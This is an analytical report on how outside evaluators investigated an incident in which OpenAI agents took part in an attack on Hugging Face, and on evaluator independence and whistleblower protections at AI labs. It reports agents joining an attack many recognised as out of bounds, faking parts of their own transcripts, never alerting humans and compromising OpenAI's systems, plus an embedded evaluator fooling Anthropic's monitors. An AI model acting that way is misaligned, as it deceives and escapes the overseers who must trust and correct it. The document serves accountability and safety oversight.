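The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. These exclusions probably protected OpenAI more than any redaction did, because they ruled out most questions about the company's own conduct.

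OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. They ended up spending six, over three visits.

| Visit | Records available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. The full set of messages between agents arrived late on the last day | Little with confidence, because they didn't know what was missing |
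| 5 to 6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The transcripts contained only a minority of the activity in the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | A further set, for a total of about 1,300 | The agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a sensible way to find dramatic moments that revealed little about what most agents did. To see how much was missing, the researchers took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. With the final set, the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

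The researchers learned from the extra records, only on their third visit, that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. They found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts. A report published after the planned two days would have missed it.

On 3 August the researchers offered to work from incomplete records if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted. Four days later they submitted a draft in which they warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then invited them back to see more complete records. The warning may have given OpenAI a reason to collect the missing records, although its own ongoing investigation might have found them anyway. Either way, an evaluator that can publish a clear account of what it wasn't shown has some bargaining power.

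The researchers also faced limits that OpenAI had less control over. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. There was far too much material to read, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. Some of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively, and METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by its AI analysts.

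OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased other passages, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details of how often the agents' virtual machines had reset. METR considered those details immaterial and stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

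The researchers submitted six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of comments or redactions. After these comments, the researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A sceptical reader might, with some reason, worry more about these edits than about the redactions, because the report marks removed quotations with curly brackets but doesn't mark changes in wording, such as from "the agent lied" to "the agent gave an inaccurate description". Some of the edits were surely improvements. The researchers could have let readers judge by publishing a list of the main edits, much as METR published both of its reviews of each Anthropic report.

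METR defended the result by saying that the authors stood by their substantive claims. It also admitted that they knew while drafting and editing that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This is a real danger, since no investigation would be worse for the public. But the same reasoning could excuse softening almost any report, and it is strongest after the worst incidents, when frank criticism matters most.

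The published report included damaging findings. It described about 700 agents joining an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, and found no case of an agent trying to alert a human. These findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but the researchers had agreed not to give a verdict on OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI accurately called the work a "third-party assessment". It also called METR and Redwood's report "independent", which is true of the report's conclusions but not of the choice of questions or the final decision about what evidence to show.

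### Editorial control after the September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators more freedom, and OpenAI followed within days. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

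| Company | Promise in September | Answer to Reuters in October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" | Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms |
| OpenAI | Evaluators should have "editorial independence", while companies can protect sensitive information | It does not seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions |

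The account of the talks depends on unnamed sources, who may have had reasons to embarrass the companies during a negotiation. The companies' on-the-record answers are more useful. Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and then confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new firms. A right of approval is editorial control, so for those firms Anthropic's position contradicts what Amodei promised.

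OpenAI's answer is consistent with its promise, which always allowed redactions. The evaluators' independence therefore depends on what OpenAI counts as confidential. One contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how much such terms can cover.

The companies have secrets worth protecting. Someone who spends months inside OpenAI could take a valuable training method to a competitor, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR reported in an August notice in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company about to hand over its internal records would reasonably want to know more.

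But some of the proposed safeguards would weaken the evaluations. According to Reuters, the two sides discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time. An engineer may be less willing to admit that a monitoring system is broken while a manager is listening. The ban on working elsewhere would do less harm if it applied only to individuals, since an evaluation organisation could still send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, none could compare two companies from the inside.

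A better agreement would list in advance what the company may redact, such as training methods, customer data and unfixed security flaws. The evaluator could publish everything else. If the two sides disagreed about a passage, an arbiter they had both chosen beforehand could read it and decide within a week. This would protect the company's secrets without letting it decide alone that an embarrassing figure is secret.

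### The evaluators' conditions

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI.

Evaluators need control over their reports, good access and protection from retaliation, all at the same time. An evaluator that controls every word of its report can still only describe what it saw, and one with excellent access may hold back if it would lose the next contract over a harsh report. Retaliation will be the hardest to prevent, because a company can always claim that it changed evaluators for some other reason. A fixed term would help. If a company had to provide access for three years whatever the evaluator published, the evaluator would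 risk much less by publishing a critical report in the first year.

Some of the signatories would gain influence from these conditions, and the letter doesn't bind any company. Neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed later that month. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four measures, but Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how companies should carry it out.

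### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR tried embedded work on a small scale before the companies made their promises. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving model and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

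These exercises show that embedded evaluators can publish findings unwelcome to a company. But the exercises had a narrow, technical purpose that the companies shared, since Anthropic and OpenAI both want monitors that work. The arrangement would face a harder test if evaluators found that a company had ignored warnings from its own staff.

The newer agreements are broader, placing METR researchers inside Anthropic and Apollo evaluators inside OpenAI. Anthropic also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said in September that it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical".

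Faculty's position could be the weakest of the three. Anthropic plans to pay Faculty for its work and, if it treats Faculty as a new firm, would also have the right to approve its reports. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate. That is a good reason to check drafts for errors, which a right to comment would allow, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be able to stop publication. METR's position is stronger because Anthropic says evaluators it already knows can decide what to publish.

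Even so, METR's control over the text hasn't given it control over the evidence. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. According to Infobae, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the second review.

Apollo should state in each public report on its work at OpenAI whether OpenAI could approve the text, how many passages OpenAI removed and whether OpenAI refused any request for access. OpenAI has already said that evaluators may disclose major redactions, so allowing them to publish a count would be a small further step.

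## Staff who disagree with their employer

Even an evaluator who works in OpenAI's offices sees only what the company agrees to show. Employees see far more and are often the first to notice when a report leaves out evidence or claims more than the tests support. An employee who notices this can object in several ways.

| Route | What it can cost | What protects the person |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing with colleagues and managers | Time and goodwill | Mostly the organisation's culture |
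| Filing a formal concern | A reputation for being difficult, since a small team may guess who filed it | The company's whistleblowing policy and, for some staff, the law |
| Going to the board | The trust of the executives who decide pay and promotion | Usually the same policy and law |
| Telling a regulator | Possibly the job | Whistleblower law, if it covers both the person and the subject |
| Consulting outside experts | The job, if the company thinks the conversation revealed secrets | The company's permission, preferably in writing |
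| Talking to the press | The job, and perhaps a lawsuit | Very little except anonymity |
| Resigning | Salary, unvested shares and any influence inside | Nothing more to lose at work, though confidentiality agreements still apply |

Colleagues can settle most disagreements by arguing, and some organisations let readers see the argument. MIRI printed a colleague's objection in its 2024 strategy announcement. But managers can also listen to a warning and carry on. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. According to the letter, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to meet the release dates. The lawmakers took this from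 the New York Times, so their letter isn't independent evidence. If the account is right, the employees raised the problem with executives, as a company should want, but their warning made no difference.

Staff need a safe way to reach the board, which can overrule executives. According to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, employees had no way to share information in confidence with the investigators after Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI accused him of leaking. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside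 researchers.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI were often still not free to speak about the company. That month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, along with a ban on mentioning the promise. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

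Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. He said he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most work.

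Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

Altman may well be right that nobody lost any shares, but a threat like this works even if nobody carries it out. It also made the evidence available to outsiders less reliable. If ten researchers left and none complained, the public couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed the agreement, because signatories had to keep it secret.

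In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Their confidentiality agreements, they complained, were so broad that staff couldn't speak up about the risks they saw. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because it protects people who report crimes and other breaches of the law, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. As The Verge summarised it, the letter asked companies to accept four principles:

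- no agreements that forbid criticism
- a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns
- freedom for current and former staff to raise concerns in public
- no retaliation against people who do so

US senators also questioned OpenAI about its agreements that year. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, thought the changes they requested were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

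### What the law protects

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, turned part of the letter into law. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or writing a contract that prevents such disclosures. The law defines frontier developers by the computing power they use to train a model. An employee is covered if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

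The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

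A covered researcher can also report that the company has broken the state's AI transparency rules. This ground matters more for research honesty, because the rules forbid a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If a risk report omits a test in which a model helped design a pathogen, she can report the omission even if she can't show that the model is dangerous. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, which would excuse many overconfident claims. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

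The law protects the researcher only if she goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. It also leaves out most of the subjects that researchers argue about. Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI's economic research, for example, concerned job losses, which are not a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. Since the law regulates frontier developers, it doesn't help a METR or MIRI researcher in a dispute with their own employer.

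The law makes retaliation easier to prove for the people it does cover. An employee who sues has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without such a rule, cases often end in stalemate. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who objected to a product launch and lost her job within weeks, in January 2026. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no good way to decide who is right.

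Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding anyone accused in them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law overall but praises it for recognising that staff need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. The law exempts individual reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary each year.

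A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by covering former employees and independent contractors. It would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

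### What companies promise their staff

A company can give whistleblowers more protection than the law requires, but outsiders can judge its policy only if it is public. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* compared eight developers. Anthropic then had no public policy, although it listed three channels for raising safety concerns and told the institute privately about its protections for people who report outside the company.

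The following month, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the new policy but called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A weakness of the policy is that Anthropic can rewrite the commitments it covers. If Anthropic deletes a commitment, staff can no longer use the policy to report a breach of it.

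OpenAI has also updated its policy on whistleblower complaints. Drew's title, *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, rates it above Anthropic's.

AIWI scores companies on openness, not on the quality of their policies, and warns that a company could score highly even if its own figures showed unhappy whistleblowers and retaliation. Such figures would still be the most useful thing a company could publish. A nervous employee would learn less from a policy that promises no retaliation than from a line stating, for example, that 12 people reported concerns last year, the company acted on five, and 11 of the 12 still work there.

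### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into a leak. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development, and two had worked closely with outsiders as part of their jobs.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the agents' records. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni was campaigning for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says that he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing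 the proposal. Wang had signed a public call to slow AI development.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later, it says, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

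| | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI has added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with disappearing messages also cited | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same |
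| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake, and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

Korbak says he got his reason verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. None of the three received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. Balesni went further in a post quoted by the Associated Press (2026), saying they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term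 interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that the Financial Express reproduces. They said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

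Later reporting mentioned the phone checks and the Signal chats but still did not give the missing details. OpenAI now spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without describing it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information. On 29 October the 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

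### What is agreed and what isn't

Both sides agree that the researchers raised safety concerns, that some of them used Signal with an outside researcher, and that OpenAI dismissed them after an investigation. They also agree on the letter's recommendations. They dispute whether anyone mishandled sensitive information and whether the researchers' views played any part in the dismissals. The public doesn't know which information OpenAI means, which written policies it relied on, or who talked to The Information.

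In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that past cases such as Aschenbrenner's made it reasonable to suspect a pretext for the firings until OpenAI proved otherwise. Those cases are a good reason to ask for proof, but they can't establish what happened this time. An employee can raise a valid concern and also break a rule. Balesni himself has allowed for a less sinister explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

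OpenAI bases its case on its policies, while the researchers base theirs partly on its norms. Both could be telling the truth, because many workplaces have rules that staff routinely break. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and if half of OpenAI's researchers use them, a written ban is a weak reason to dismiss three. Evidence that might have cleared the three or shown they were at fault also disappeared with the messages.

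OpenAI has a fair reason to keep personnel files private, but it has publicly accused three named people of misconduct in terms too vague for them to answer. It could give the file to an outside lawyer whom both sides accept. Without revealing any secrets, the lawyer could then publish whether the three broke a written rule and whether OpenAI has treated other staff who did the same thing in the same way. Without something like this, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

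### How unclear rules silence people

The dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI was right to make them. Suppose an employee could usefully discuss 20 subjects with an outside evaluator, and one of them is forbidden. If she knows which one, she avoids it and discusses the other 19. If she knows only that colleagues lost their jobs over something, each subject she discusses carries a 1 in 20 chance of losing her career and perhaps millions of dollars in shares. She gains nothing personally from the conversation, so it is sensible for her to stay quiet about all 20.

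Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is hardly a neutral witness, and people who weren't afraid had less reason to contact him. But the fear would be reasonable, given how little OpenAI has explained. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do this without conceding anything about the dismissals.

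Anthropic set a clearer rule for its arrangement with METR. It told employees that they should share information with METR's embedded researchers except in listed categories, so employees don't have to guess what they can share. One of those categories is model architectures, the internal designs of models, which Anthropic thinks are especially likely to leak. This exclusion also covers the subject that most worried the three OpenAI researchers, since a new architecture could make a model's reasoning unreadable.

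OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, signed on 16 November, treat staff conversations differently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms for Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

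The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and Apollo's right to mention a refusal is valuable. But Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what a claim is to get it confirmed. If only four people know that a monitoring system failed in March, OpenAI could soon work out who told Apollo. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for documents that support a claim before asking OpenAI about it.

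### Resignations in 2026

Other researchers left by choice and explained why. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter online. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. This corrected some headlines but didn't address his claim, which was difficult to answer because he didn't describe a decision in which Anthropic had set its values aside.

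Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would be kept private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but worried that advertising revenue would create strong incentives to override them later. Her warning is more useful to outsiders than Sharma's letter because it could prove wrong, and anyone can check it by comparing OpenAI's advertising rules in 2028 with those of 2026.

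Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, days after METR reported on the Hugging Face attack, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning was mainly about the technology and what insiders believe, so it is weaker evidence than Hitzig's essay about whether a company keeps its promises. After he left, Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing frontier research, so Anthropic's leadership didn't treat his concern as absurd.

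Giving up money makes a person's sincerity more believable, as it did for Kokotajlo, but their forecast can still be wrong.

### Hearing from the people who stay

People who think their employer behaves well rarely publish essays about it, so the public hears mostly from those who leave. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who left over the following months, and four of them appear not to have signed. If those eight had been typical of the staff, the expected number of non-signers among them would have been 0.4. The people who spoke out in 2024 were therefore already unusual among the staff in November 2023.

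The majority of staff aren't necessarily more reliable than the dissenters. Staff who signed the 2023 letter owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI surviving, and joining the 5% who didn't sign took some courage. Staff can also look more content because critics have left. Suppose a safety team has 100 members, of whom 30 think the company misuses evidence. If 15 of the critics and seven others leave, the critics' share falls from 30% to 19%, even though the company has changed nothing.

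Testimony is most reliable about specific events the person witnessed. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said his team had been "struggling for compute", although the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. OpenAI could have published figures to refute this if it was false. His broader remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is a judgement, and a colleague with the same information might disagree.

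The closest thing to a count of current staff's opinions is a petition for the US government to pace AI development. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of employees at frontier companies. Employees who didn't sign may disagree, may never have seen the petition, or may have kept quiet to protect their jobs. The petition also concerned the speed of development, not honesty.

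An outside body could find out much more with an anonymous survey of everyone who has worked on safety at a company in the past three years, including those who left. The survey should ask about events as well as feelings, for example whether the respondent has seen a manager remove an unwelcome result from a report. The company would need to agree beforehand that the results and response rate could be published. If only 20% replied, readers would know that the survey, like the resignation letters, might not represent safety staff as a whole.
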